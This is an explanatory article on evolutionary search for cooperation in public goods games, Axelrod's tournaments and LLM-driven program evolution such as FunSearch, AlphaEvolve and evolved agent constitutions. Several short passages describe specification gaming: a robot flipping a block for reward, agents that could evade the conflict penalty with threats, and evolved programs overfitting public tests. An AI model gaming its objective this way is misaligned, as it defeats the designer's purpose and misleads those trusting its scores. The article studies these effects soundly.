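# Evolving strategies among cooperating agents under fixed objectives and limits on cheating

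## Social dilemmas, fitness and what a designer can fix

In evolutionary search, a program generates candidate rules, tests each one in a simulation, keeps those with the highest scores and makes changed copies of them. Researchers in biology, game theory and artificial intelligence use it to study how agents that share a resource or a task come to cooperate. The designer chooses what to measure, whose results count and which actions are forbidden, and the search finds the rules. Sometimes it finds rules that score well but defeat the purpose the score was meant to serve.

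Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (May 2026), in *Internal vs. External*, let six agents, all running on the language model GPT-OSS-120B, share a pool for 40 rounds. In each round, every agent receives 10 tokens and decides how many to pay in. The simulation multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally among the agents still in the game, whatever each paid. Tokens an agent keeps add to its wealth. Agents can also spend tokens to reduce another agent's wealth. Every ten rounds, a routine named the Overseer removes the poorest agent, so two of the six remain at the end.

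The experiment evolves a constitution, a list of natural-language rules in order of priority that is inserted into every agent's instructions. The search started from an empty list, and a language model proposed additions and changes over 30 iterations. Under the three rules in the final list, an agent contributes all 10 tokens every round, spends one token to punish an agent that contributed less in the previous round, and announces that it will contribute. The game, the score and the removals stayed fixed throughout. Groups under these rules scored 0.472 on average, compared with 0.376 for groups whose agents voted on their own rules and 0.336 for groups with no rules.

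In a second set of runs, the experimenters lowered the multiplier to 0.75 without changing the evolved rules. Each token contributed to the pool was now worth only 0.75 tokens, but the agents still contributed everything they had. The evolved rules, which had ranked first among the three methods, now ranked last.

### The basic terms

A *strategy* is whatever determines what an agent does in each situation. It can be a table, a program or, as here, a text. The *objective* is what the designer has chosen to measure and reward. Niranjani and colleagues chose a "stability score":

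score = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

Productivity is the agents' average wealth divided by what they would have earned if everyone had always contributed everything. Survival is the fraction of agents left at the end, and conflict is the fraction of the token budget spent on punishment. *Fitness* is the number the search uses to decide which candidates to keep and copy. In this experiment it is the score from one simulated game, but a designer can compute it from the objective in other ways, such as averaging several games or subtracting an opponent's score. The *evaluator* is the code and simulation that run a candidate and return its score.

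Small choices in the objective have large effects. The Overseer always removes four agents, so survival is one third for every candidate in the pool game and adds the same 0.1 to every score. Productivity is measured against what universal contribution would earn, which is 15 tokens a round at a multiplier of 1.5 and 7.5 at 0.75. In the runs that varied the multiplier, the evolved rules therefore scored 0.470 at 1.5 and 0.477 at 0.75, although the agents' income had halved. The damage was visible only in comparison with the other groups, which scored 0.536 and 0.513 at the lower multiplier.

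A *limit* is a restriction that candidates either cannot break or are penalized for breaking, whatever they score. An agent in the pool game cannot contribute more than 10 tokens, and the search can edit only one marked block of the file, a block that holds the rules but not the game. The conflict term is a softer limit because agents may punish, but doing so lowers the score.

*Gaming* means scoring well on the objective, or passing a limit, in a way that defeats its purpose. It is also called specification gaming or reward hacking. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to flip the red block over instead. Agents could do something similar in the pool game, because conflict counts only the tokens spent on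 punishment. If they controlled each other's behavior with threatening messages instead, their conflict score would be zero.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The pool is hard to sustain because each agent earns more by keeping its tokens, whatever the others do. The smallest game with this structure has two players. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation tested it in early 1950 by having two colleagues play it a hundred times in succession. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners in separate cells, each of whom can confess or stay silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) gives the general form. Each player cooperates or defects, and there are four payoffs: the temptation T for defecting alone, the reward R when both cooperate, the punishment P when both defect, and the "sucker" payoff S for cooperating alone.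 The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S.

Two agents with 10 tokens each and a pool multiplier of 1.5 are in this position. The table shows the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | The other cooperates (pays in 10) | The other defects (keeps 10) |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 15 | S = 7.5 |
| **Defect** | T = 17.5 | P = 10 |

Defecting earns 17.5 instead of 15 against a cooperator, and 10 instead of 7.5 against a defector. Defection is therefore the *dominant* move, the better one whatever the other player does. But two players who both defect get 10 each, when they could have had 15 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome from which neither player gains by changing its move alone. Some definitions also require R to be at least the average of T and S (here 15 against 12.5), which rules out games where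 both players would do better by mixing cooperation and defection than by always cooperating.

### The public goods game

With more than two players the same problem is called the public goods game. Let each of n agents have an endowment e, let agent i contribute cᵢ, and let m be the multiplier. The payoff, in the form that *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (2010) uses for its trials with human players, is

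payoff of agent i = e − cᵢ + (m/n) × (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

that is, the endowment minus the agent's own contribution, plus an equal share of the multiplied pool. A contributed token costs its owner 1 and brings back m/n. For the six agents m/n is 1.5/6, or 0.25, so a full contribution of 10 tokens gives 2.5 to every agent, the contributor included. The payoffs follow by counting contributors.

| Other agents who contribute 10 | Payoff for keeping 10 | Payoff for contributing 10 |
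|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 22.5 | 15 |

If all six agents contribute, each gets 15 tokens. If all keep their tokens, each gets 10. If one agent free-rides, taking its share of the pool without contributing, it gets 22.5 and the five contributors get 12.5 each. Whatever the others do, an agent in a group of six gets 7.5 more tokens by keeping its own than by contributing them. Keeping remains the better choice after the removals in the six-agent experiment, because a contributor's return on each token rises from 0.25 to only 0.5 as the group shrinks from six to three, and never reaches 1.

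*Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (Hauert and McAvoy, 2024) points out that one round of a linear public goods game is equivalent to each agent playing a separate two-player game with every other member, in which a cooperator pays a cost to give its partner a larger benefit. In the six-agent pool, the cost is 1.5 and the benefit 2.5 for each of the five partners. When all six contribute, each gains 5 × (2.5 − 1.5) = 5 tokens on top of its 10, which again makes 15. The paper also cautions that public goods in nature are seldom linear. When each additional contributor raises or lowers the multiplier, contributing can become the better choice for some numbers of contributors and not for others.

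Whether the game is a dilemma depends on the multiplier, m. Below 1, the pool returns less than the agents put in. At 0.75, six agents who each contribute all 10 of their tokens get back 7.5 each, so the group and the individual both do best by keeping everything. Above n, there is again no dilemma, because a contributed token returns more than 1 to the agent that gave it. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) sets out both cases and restricts the game to 1 < m < n for this reason.

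When m is above n, an agent earns more by contributing than by keeping its tokens, but a free-rider still earns more than its partners. With m = 9 and six agents, an agent whose five partners all contribute gets 90 by contributing and 85 by keeping. If it keeps, its partners get only 75 each. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas* (Gokhale and Hauert, 2016) notes this pattern and uses it to define a social dilemma: groups of cooperators do better than groups of defectors, but defectors do better than cooperators within a mixed group. The psychologist Robyn Dawes's definition, as *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* presents it, compares an agent's own payoffs: everyone prefers general cooperation to general defection, yet each agent gains by switching to defection. The definitions agree when m is between 1 and n but differ when m is above n. Dawes's definition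 is used here, but any procedure that ranks agents within a group, as the Overseer does, rewards free-riding even where there is no dilemma by that definition.

Many people come to follow the dominant strategy over repeated rounds, though not from the first. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), each member of a four-person group received 20 tokens per round, and each contributed token paid 0.4 to every member (m = 1.6). By the tenth and last round, 53 to 75 percent of participants contributed nothing, and the rest contributed little. This result changed sharply when participants could punish one another at their own expense.

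### Shared-rule search and competitive selection

Two searches can use the same pool and the same payoffs and arrive at opposite strategies, because they compare different things.

In *shared-rule search*, all agents in a group follow the same candidate rule set, and the group's result is that rule set's fitness. The six-agent experiment uses this approach, which it took from Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026). *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* defines a society as a set of agents, an environment and a single shared constitution, and searches for the constitution with the highest expected score. In the pool, such a search compares a group where everyone contributes and gets 15 each with a group where everyone keeps and gets 10 each. Contributing scores higher whenever m is above 1. Group size, which creates the temptation to free-ride, does not affect the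 comparison.

In *competitive selection* different strategies meet in one population, and each spreads according to its own payoff. Now the relevant figures are 22.5 for the free-rider and 12.5 for the contributors beside it. Hauert and McAvoy describe two ways in which payoff turns into spread: successful agents leave more offspring with the same strategy, or other agents imitate them. In a common version of the second, an agent with payoff u compares itself with another whose payoff is v, and copies the other's strategy with probability

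1 / (1 + e^(−w(v − u)))

where w sets how strongly payoffs matter. Suppose that a share x of a large population contributes and that groups of six form at random. A contributor then expects 2.5 + 12.5x tokens and a free-rider 10 + 12.5x. The gap is 7.5 at every x. With w = 0.1, a contributor that compares itself with a free-rider switches with probability 0.68, while a free-rider facing a contributor switches with probability 0.32. Contributors dwindle from any starting share short of the whole population, and the average payoff, 10 + 5x, slides from nearly 15 towards 10, even though imitation at each step runs mostly towards the strategy that earns more. In general, according to *Cooperation and competition between pair and multi-player social games in spatial populations*, cooperators in a well-mixed population cannot survive a public goods game with a multiplier below the group size.

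Cooperation can survive competitive selection under other conditions, for instance when agents meet the same partners repeatedly or when cooperators mostly meet each other. In shared-rule search, it doesn't have to survive such selection. A rule set that would ruin any agent following it alone can still get the top score, because all the agents follow it together. The agents in the six-agent experiment did have private reasons to disobey. Their instructions stressed that the poorest would be eliminated, and an agent that quietly kept its tokens would have outlasted the rest if the others had not punished it. But its strategy would not have spread, because the search copies the shared text and not the richest agent's behavior. The score of 0.472 is therefore good evidence that the three rules coordinate a group that adopts them, but very little evidence about what would happen if one member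 could adopt different rules.

Several recent designs fall between these extremes. *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) puts three agents with cooperative rules and three with free-riding rules into one pool, gives each faction its own constitution and score, and updates the factions in turn. Rival strategies meet in this game, but members of a faction still share one text, and neither faction's rules can displace the other's. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) includes a less demanding check without evolution, in which one agent of a different type joins three of the same type in a four-player public goods game. *CoopEval* (2026) comes closer to competitive selection by letting the shares of different language models in a population grow or shrink with their payoffs. Some models that do well in the initial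 mix decline as the mix changes, probably because they depended on partners that their own success drove out.

### What is scored, who is credited, what is forbidden

A designer who does not write the strategies still fixes these three things.

The same search can produce quite different behaviour depending on *what is scored*. Kumar, Singh and colleagues used three fitness targets for their factions: a faction's own score, its own score minus the opponent's, and, for the free-riding side, 1 minus the opponent's score. In a second environment, the factions built separate projects from gathered resources. The researchers first gave the supposed adversary its own score as the target, so its fitness did not depend on harming anyone. It became a productive builder, and the two factions' scores were almost uncorrelated (+0.088).

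*Who is credited* determines whether free-riding counts as an improvement. When one of six contributors stops paying in, its own payoff rises from 15 to 22.5 and the group's total falls from 90 to 85. The search copies this change if it credits the individual and discards it if it credits the group.

*What is forbidden* depends on what the code prevents. The simulation enforces the ceiling of 10 tokens per contribution, so rewording the rules cannot lift it. The evolved constitution also caps punishment at one token a round, but that cap is part of the strategy and holds only as long as the agents comply. One group of agents that voted on their own rules adopted a minimum contribution with automatic deductions for anyone who fell short, but no part of the simulation made the deductions.

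## How evolutionary search finds strategies

Evolutionary searches differ mainly in how they represent strategies, how strongly they favor high-scoring ones, and what method they use to modify them. These choices limit which strategies a search can reach, whatever the objective.

### The steps of the loop

The designer first chooses a *representation*, the form in which the computer stores and alters a strategy. For an agent in the six-player pool game that reacts to the previous round, a table with an entry for every combination of six contributions, each from 0 to 10 tokens, needs 11⁶ = 1,771,561 entries. A table based only on how many of the other five agents contributed all 10 tokens needs six. The small table is much easier to search, but an agent that uses it cannot treat a partner that contributed 9 tokens differently from one that contributed nothing.

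The first population can consist of random strategies or of copies of one crude strategy that the designer supplies. The evaluator then runs each candidate and returns its fitness. In a game the result also depends on the other players, so the designer has to choose who each candidate plays with.

*Selection* picks the candidates to copy. Copying only the best one brings quick gains and then stalls, because the whole population soon descends from a single ancestor. Most designs therefore give weaker candidates some chance. One example is FunSearch, a program-evolving system from Google DeepMind that Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe. It groups programs that have identical test results and picks group i with probability

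e^(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/T)

where sᵢ is the group's score and T is a "temperature". At T = 0.1, a lead of 0.1 makes the search 2.7 times as likely to pick a group. At T = 0.05, the same lead makes it 7.4 times as likely.

*Variation* turns the selected parents into new candidates. Mutation changes one parent, while crossover combines parts of two. *Replacement* makes room for the offspring, which can replace the whole population at once or enter it one at a time. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop for language-model systems that ends when a satisfactory solution appears, the budget runs out or the researcher stops it. None of these conditions shows that the search has found the best possible strategy.

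### What can evolve

| Representation | What the search can express | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | A fixed response to each listed situation | Every response, but not which ones ever come into play |
| Neural network | Graded responses to many inputs at once | Behavior in tests; the weights explain little |
| Machine code | Any computation the instruction set allows | Every instruction, but its purpose only after slow analysis |
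| Program in a high-level language | The same computations, in named and reusable parts | The logic, usually by reading it |
| Natural-language rules | Anything a language model can follow, including vague instructions | The wording, but not how a model will apply it |

Lookup tables are transparent but grow quickly. In a two-player game with two moves, a table that covers the last three rounds has 4³ = 64 entries, and one that covers five rounds has 1,024. A neural controller avoids this growth by computing its action from weighted sums of its inputs, and the search changes the weights. However, Romera-Paredes and colleagues note that it is notoriously hard to verify that a neural network meets a design specification.

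Random changes to ordinary source code usually break its syntax, but an instruction set can be designed so that almost any sequence of instructions runs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues suggest that earlier machine-learning work on speeding up programs used assembly, the readable form of machine code, because good random edits are hard to design for high-level languages. Language models removed much of this difficulty. High-level programs can also be very compact. For one mathematical problem, FunSearch found a program of a few lines that generates a set of more than 200,000 vectors. By reading another evolved program, the researchers noticed a symmetry and used it to find better solutions.

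Kumar and colleagues make the same case for constitutions, since people can read the rules directly but can't read a neural policy. But a model has to interpret rules written in English. If a different model runs the agents, the same text may produce different behavior, which cannot happen with a lookup table.

### Axelrod's genetic algorithm

The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments in which submitted programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit for tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move, won both. In *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1987) then asked whether John Holland's genetic algorithm, a search that uses mutation and crossover, could start from random strategies and find ones as good as tit for tat.

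Each strategy was a lookup table that chose a player's next move based on the previous three moves. Each player could cooperate (C) or defect (D), so each past move had four possible outcomes and there were 64 possible histories. The table held one letter for each history, giving the move to play. Because a game starts with no history, six more letters encoded what both players were assumed to have done in the three moves before the first. A complete strategy was therefore a string of 70 letters, and there are 2⁷⁰, or about 10²¹, such strings.

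Axelrod used eight of the 62 entries from the second tournament as opponents. A rule's results against these eight accounted for 98 percent of the variance in scores against the full field. Each run started with 20 random strings. Every strategy played 151 moves against each opponent, and its fitness was a weighted average of the eight scores. An average strategy got one mating, one a standard deviation above average got two, and one a standard deviation below got none.

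Each pair of parents had two offspring. Crossover broke both strings at the same point and exchanged the pieces. If an all-C string and an all-D string break after the third letter, one child has three Cs and 67 Ds, and the other has three Ds and 67 Cs. Each string averaged one crossover and half a mutation. A run lasted 50 generations, so it tested at most 1,000 of the 10²¹ possible strings. Axelrod did 40 runs.

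The median strategy in the evolved populations did as well as tit for tat, and the evolved strategies made the same choice as tit for tat 95 percent of the time. Nearly all of them kept cooperating after three rounds of mutual cooperation and defected when the other player defected without provocation. They cooperated again once the other player did, but kept defecting after three rounds of mutual defection.

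In 11 of the 40 runs, the median strategy scored at least 450 points, substantially more than tit for tat's 428. These strategies defected on the first move, and sometimes on the second, to see how the opponent responded. They exploited one of the eight opponents and "apologized" to most of the others, though cooperation with two of them fell somewhat. No tournament entry had managed this. Axelrod doubted that these strategies would do well elsewhere. If the opponents' numbers also depended on their payoffs, the exploited opponent would become rarer and the exploiters would lose their advantage.

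The other runs had settled on a local optimum, a strategy that no small change improves. In a population of reciprocators, a strategy that defects first loses points unless the rest of its table can already use the information it gains. Axelrod found that something better existed only because he repeated the experiment. He also did 40 runs without crossover, and only five of them reached the higher level. He concluded that crossover helps, but 11 runs with crossover against five without is modest evidence, and the difference is only just significant in a one-tailed test at the 5 percent level.

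In these experiments the strategies competed to be copied but never played each other. Axelrod then tested competitive selection in ten further runs, where each of the 20 strategies played the other 19. At first cooperation declined, because random strategies hardly respond to what their partner does, and defecting scores better against an unresponsive partner. After ten to twenty generations the trend reversed, because some strategies had begun to return cooperation. These strategies did very well with each other, and defectors could not exploit them for long.

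A strategy that succeeds against the strategies it evolved alongside may still fail against others. *The Exploitation of Cooperation in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes evolving opponents as a "moving target" and, in separate experiments, tests how robust the evolved strategies are against a wider range of opponents.

### The replicator equation and the Moran process

The replicator equation describes selection without the details of genes or code. Let xᵢ be the share of strategy i in a very large population, fᵢ its fitness and f̄ = Σ xⱼfⱼ the average fitness. Then

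dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

A strategy grows when it does better than average. The version for separate generations is

xᵢ′ = xᵢfᵢ / f̄

In the pool game from the previous section, the strategy that spreads depends on what fᵢ measures. Suppose that half the candidates always contribute and the other half are free-riders, who always keep their tokens. In shared-rule search, each member of a group of contributors gets 15 tokens and each member of a group of free-riders gets 10, so the average is 12.5. The contributors' share rises to 0.5 × 15 / 12.5 = 0.60 in the next generation. In competitive selection with random groups of six, the expected payoff is 8.75 tokens for a contributor and 16.25 for a free-rider. The average is still 12.5, but the contributors' share falls to 0.5 × 8.75 / 12.5 = 0.35.

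Repeated play can reverse the second result. The Axelrod documentation's *Background to Axelrod’s Tournament* gives the prisoner's dilemma payoffs as T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Over 151 moves, two tit-for-tat players score 453 each, and two constant defectors score 151 each. When a defector plays tit for tat, the defector scores 155 and tit for tat scores 150. If tit for tat has a share x of the population, its fitness is 150 + 303x and the defectors' fitness is 151 + 4x, so tit for tat grows whenever x exceeds 1/299. From 10 percent, it rises to 11.7 percent in one generation. In a population of 20 where everyone plays everyone else, a single tit-for-tat player does slightly worse than the defectors (150 against an average of 151.2), but two do better (165.9 against 151.4). This helps explain the recovery in Axelrod's evolving populations, although their members were more varied than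 these two types.

The equation leaves out chance, which matters in a population of 20. The Moran process includes it. At each step one individual reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its copy replaces a random member of the population. If a single newcomer has fitness r and the other N − 1 individuals have fitness 1, its descendants eventually take over the whole population with probability

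(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)

For N = 20 and r = 1.1, the probability of taking over is 0.107, so a strategy that is 10 percent better than its rivals still disappears about nine times out of ten. A strategy that is no better takes over with probability 0.05, and one that is 10 percent worse does so with probability 0.015.

Chance can also remove strategies that are as good as any other. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024), in *Extension to any number of strategies*, simulate 500 agents that play rock-paper-scissors and sometimes copy a random agent whose last payoff was higher. When one strategy becomes common, the strategy that beats it spreads. These swings grow until one strategy dies out, and then whichever of the remaining two beats the other takes over. Imitation cannot bring back a lost strategy or invent a new one, so a search needs a mutation operator to do either.

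### Language models as mutation operators

Axelrod's mutations flipped letters blindly. A language model can read a program, propose a change that makes sense and return code that usually runs.

FunSearch (2023) prompts a language model with two earlier programs in order of score, labeled versions 0 and 1. The model then completes an empty function labeled version 2, and it can combine the two parent programs as well as modify them. The evaluator discards programs that exceed the time or memory limit or return invalid output. The others enter a database with their scores, and the search draws new parents from it. FunSearch's results took on the order of a million samples from the model.

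In May 2025 Google DeepMind presented a successor. According to Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, thousands of samples are enough for it, and it can evolve files of hundreds of lines where FunSearch evolved single functions of up to 20. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) divides the system into a generator, the language model that introduces variation, and an evaluator that the user typically supplies. One pass through the loop works like this:

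1. The database supplies a parent program and several others as inspiration.
2. The system builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and the instructions for the task.
3. The model returns a patch, which quotes the exact lines to replace and gives the new ones. For short programs or drastic changes, the user can have it rewrite the whole block.
4. The system applies the patch and the evaluator runs the result, often on small, easy tests first, so that poor candidates cost little.
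5. The new program goes into the database with its scores.

AlphaEvolve is now available as a cloud service. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, the service supplies the models, the program database and the component that assembles prompts. The constitution experiments used OpenEvolve, an open-source system with the same basic design. OpenEvolve's sample configuration puts three top programs and two chosen to be different in each prompt, and can add error messages from earlier runs. Other systems choose parents differently. According to Cheng and colleagues, GEPA draws them from candidates that do best on different test cases, while ShinkaEvolve favors novel programs and those with few offspring.

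The model's training strongly influences what it proposes. A random flip is as likely to turn a C into a D as the reverse, whatever the letters mean. A language model assigns high probability to changes that resemble text it has seen, and almost none to many others that would also run. Romera-Paredes and colleagues regard this tendency towards human-like code as an advantage over older methods. Training can also bring in ideas from distant fields. In one case study by Cheng and colleagues, GPT-5 balanced the load on a group of processors with Hamilton's method of apportionment, which comes from political science.

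But a good result may then owe more to the model's knowledge than to selection. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs of four such systems. Adjusting numerical constants was the most common type of edit. In a typical run, about 30 percent of the added lines were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. On mathematical tasks, the researchers also took single programs from the middle of a run and tuned only their constants with a conventional optimizer. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program of the entire run.

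The same doubt applies to evolved cooperation. The rules that evolved for the six-agent pool demand full contribution and punishment of free-riders, but both ideas appear in the text language models are trained on. The rules' score therefore does not show that they came from selection rather than from the model's training. Comparing them with the same model's proposals without selection would be a better test. The designer's wording can also influence the result. OpenEvolve's documentation calls the standing instructions to the model "arguably the most important component" and recommends adding guidance wherever a search gets stuck.

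### Islands and the MAP-Elites grid

A search that keeps only high scorers soon fills up with near-copies. *Islands* delay this by dividing the population into groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange candidates. Every four hours, FunSearch discards the half of its islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a random surviving island. The constitution search of Kumar and colleagues used three islands of ten candidates each and sent the top 20 percent to neighboring islands every five iterations. The islands behave like one population if migration is too frequent, and good ideas don't spread if it is too rare. Migration can also spread cooperation from one evolving population to others, as Hourigan and Eck found in *The Genetic Algorithm, the Evolution of Cooperation, and "Niceness"*.

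*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced MAP-Elites, an algorithm that directly preserves different kinds of candidate. The designer chooses a performance measure and a few features, then divides each feature's range into intervals to form a grid in which each cell stands for one kind of candidate. The algorithm places some random candidates in their cells, then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, makes a changed copy of its occupant, and measures the copy's features and performance. The copy enters the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or if the copy outperforms the candidate already there.

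For the pool game, the features could be the average contribution and the amount of punishment. The grid would then keep the best strategy without punishment even while strategies with punishment scored higher. A small change to that strategy could later produce one that scores higher than any of them. Mouret and Clune report that searching all the cells together gives better results in each cell than searching each separately, partly because a good candidate for one cell often descends from the occupant of another.

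The features matter as much as the performance measure. Kumar and colleagues used an 8 × 8 grid whose axes were the complexity of the rules and the stability score itself. Such a grid keeps weak constitutions as well as strong ones, because the two occupy different cells. But if two equally complex constitutions have similar scores, the grid keeps only one, even if one relies on punishment and the other on messages.

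### Noisy scores

Two simulations of the same strategy can give different scores because the starting conditions vary or because a language model's output is partly random. Rakshit, Konar and Das explain in *Noisy Evolutionary Optimization Algorithms* that such noise makes it hard to select the better candidates. One remedy they discuss is to score each candidate several times.

Suppose that each run returns the candidate's true average plus an independent random error with variance σ². The errors of K runs add up to a variance of Kσ². Taking the mean divides the sum by K and therefore the variance by K²:

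variance of the mean = Kσ² / K² = σ² / K

The typical error is the square root of this, so it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√K, and halving it takes four times as many runs. With a fixed total number of runs, testing each candidate more often also means testing fewer candidates. For example, 60 runs can test 30 candidates twice each or six candidates ten times each.

Averaging over runs reduces the error in each score, but the top score is still too high on average because the search picks it partly for its luck. If 30 rule sets all have a true score of 0.50 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 per run, the top score will average about 0.57 with two runs each and about 0.53 with ten, entirely through luck. When rule sets differ in quality, the winner is usually better than average, but by less than its score suggests.

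In the search by Kumar and colleagues, for example, the winning constitution scored 0.577 on the two runs used for selection. Its average over ten runs, including those two, was 0.556, so the eight new runs must have averaged about 0.551. The drop is small compared with the rise from 0.104 during the search, but it is in the direction expected from selection bias. Only runs that played no part in selection give an unbiased estimate.

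Luck can also distort the search while it is running. In a MAP-Elites grid, a mediocre candidate with one lucky score keeps its cell until another candidate scores higher, unless the search evaluates it again. Algorithms that keep a single candidate and compare it with one changed copy at a time are especially vulnerable to noise. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (2024) reports that, when a candidate is a string of n bits, these algorithms can usually tolerate no more than about one noisy evaluation every n/log(n) iterations, and that a moderately large population makes a search much more robust.

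The outcome also varies from one full search to the next. Only four of FunSearch's 140 attempts at one mathematical problem found the record solution. When Cheng and colleagues ran OpenEvolve three times on a data-transfer problem, the average cost was 927 with a spread of 171, while GEPA averaged 690 with a spread of 74. Comparing single runs could easily have given a misleading estimate of the difference between the two systems.

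If a candidate has adapted to specific test cases, more runs on those cases do not help. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs for competitive programming problems on private tests that the search had never used. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 percent of their problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose during the search while its private score fell by 1,610 rating points.

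## What the objective rewards

A search ranks candidates by a single number, but designers usually care about several things, such as how much a group produces, how many of its members survive and how they treat each other. To combine these aims, the designer has to decide how much of one is worth giving up for another. The search then applies that decision to every candidate, including ones the designer did not foresee.

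### From several aims to one number

Suppose that three rule sets lead to the following payoffs in a group of three agents.

| Rule set | Payoffs | Total | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70, 40, 10 | 120 | 28,000 | 10 |
| B | 50, 40, 26 | 116 | 52,000 | 26 |
| C | 36, 36, 36 | 108 | 46,656 | 36 |

*Total welfare*, the utilitarian measure, ranks A first. The *welfare of the worst-off*, or maximin, which economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls, ranks C first. The *product of the payoffs*, or Nash welfare, ranks B first, because doubling a poor agent's payoff raises the product as much as doubling a rich agent's.

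One formula covers all three measures. *FairDICE* (2025), which presents a method for learning to serve several objectives at once, converts each payoff x into

u(x) = x^(1−α) / (1 − α), or log x if α = 1

and adds up the results. At α = 0 the sum is total welfare. At α = 1 it ranks outcomes as the product does, and as α grows it approaches the welfare of the worst-off. In the example, C is already narrowly ahead of B at α = 2. For α of 1 or more, the formula needs positive payoffs, so it does not suit games in which some agents end with a loss.

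A weighted sum is the most common choice. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that when the quantities are different people's payoffs, such a sum may greatly reduce what some people get for the sake of overall efficiency, as A does for its third agent. If the quantities are of different kinds, such as output and survival, the weights are exchange rates between them.

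An objective can also score cooperation itself, but counting only cooperators leaves out the welfare that punishment destroys. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) models an institution that spends θ on punishing each defector, which lowers the defector's payoff by kθ. If the institution's spending counts as a loss, each punishment reduces total welfare by (1 + k)θ. Harsher punishment makes cooperation more frequent, but Nguyen and colleagues find a systematic gap between the incentives that are best for cooperation or cost and those that are best for welfare.

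### The stability score

The score in the six-agent pool experiment came from Kumar and colleagues, who designed it for a different game:

score = 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C, or 0 if the result is negative

Six agents running GPT-OSS-120B move around a 6 × 6 grid for 40 turns. One team of three needs 150 units of wood to build a shelter, and the other needs 120 units of stone and 30 gems to build a market. Each agent sees only its own cell and the eight around it. Every turn it chooses one action: move, gather, deposit, give, send a message, attack, steal or rest. An attack has a 25 percent chance of killing its target. Every ten turns the Overseer removes the agent that has deposited the least.

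Here, productivity P is the average completion of the two projects, V is again the share of survivors, and conflict C is the number of attacks and thefts divided by ten, capped at 1.

One more survivor adds 0.3/6 = 0.05 to the score, as much as ten percentage points of productivity. An attack subtracts 0.02, as much as four percentage points. A constitution that caused one more attack and one more death but raised productivity by 15 percentage points would therefore score higher. Because C is capped at 1, attacks after the tenth don't directly lower the score.

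Kumar and colleagues explain the first weight as a utilitarian concern for output, the second as a Rawlsian concern for the worst-off and the third as a penalty for harm. The second explanation does not fit the game, because a constitution cannot protect the agent at the bottom of the ranking. As in the pool game, the four removals cap V at one third, so this term can add at most 0.1, which a constitution can lose by making agents kill each other. The highest possible score is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6.

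### How the score rose

The search started from an adversarial constitution that told agents to sabotage the other team, hoard resources and put their own survival first. It ran for 30 iterations on three islands and scored each candidate on two simulations. These were the main steps:

| Iteration | Score | Productivity | Social actions | Change in strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2% | 7% | Adversarial starting rules |
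| 1 | 0.104 | 9% | 44% | Agents begin to gather cooperatively |
| 4 | 0.147 | 9% | 29% | Agents stop attacking |
| 11 | 0.254 | 31% | 33% | The same strategy on a larger scale |
| 18 | 0.517 | 83% | 25% | Agents go for what their team lacks most |
| 23 | 0.577 | 95% | 0.4% | Agents deposit before doing anything else |

"Social actions" is the share of all actions that are messages or gifts. From iteration 4 on, every score in the table equals half the productivity plus 0.1, apart from rounding. Conflict had disappeared and survival had reached its ceiling, so the search was now improving only the building work, one of the objective's three aims.

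The winning constitution has seven rules, in order of priority:

1. If you carry a resource your team needs, deposit it immediately.
2. Keep your total deposits above those of your lowest teammate.
3. If you carry nothing your team needs and stand on a needed resource, gather it.
4. Move toward the resource with the largest shortfall, and avoid a cell that a teammate is heading for.
5. Give surplus resources to nearby teammates.
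6. Broadcast a message only if you find a cell with at least two needed units.
7. Do not attack or steal unless another agent attacked you in the same turn.

According to the full text of the seventh rule, the agents should reduce conflict because less conflict "protects score". The language model that proposed the changes had received the score and the conflict rate, and it wrote the objective into the rules.

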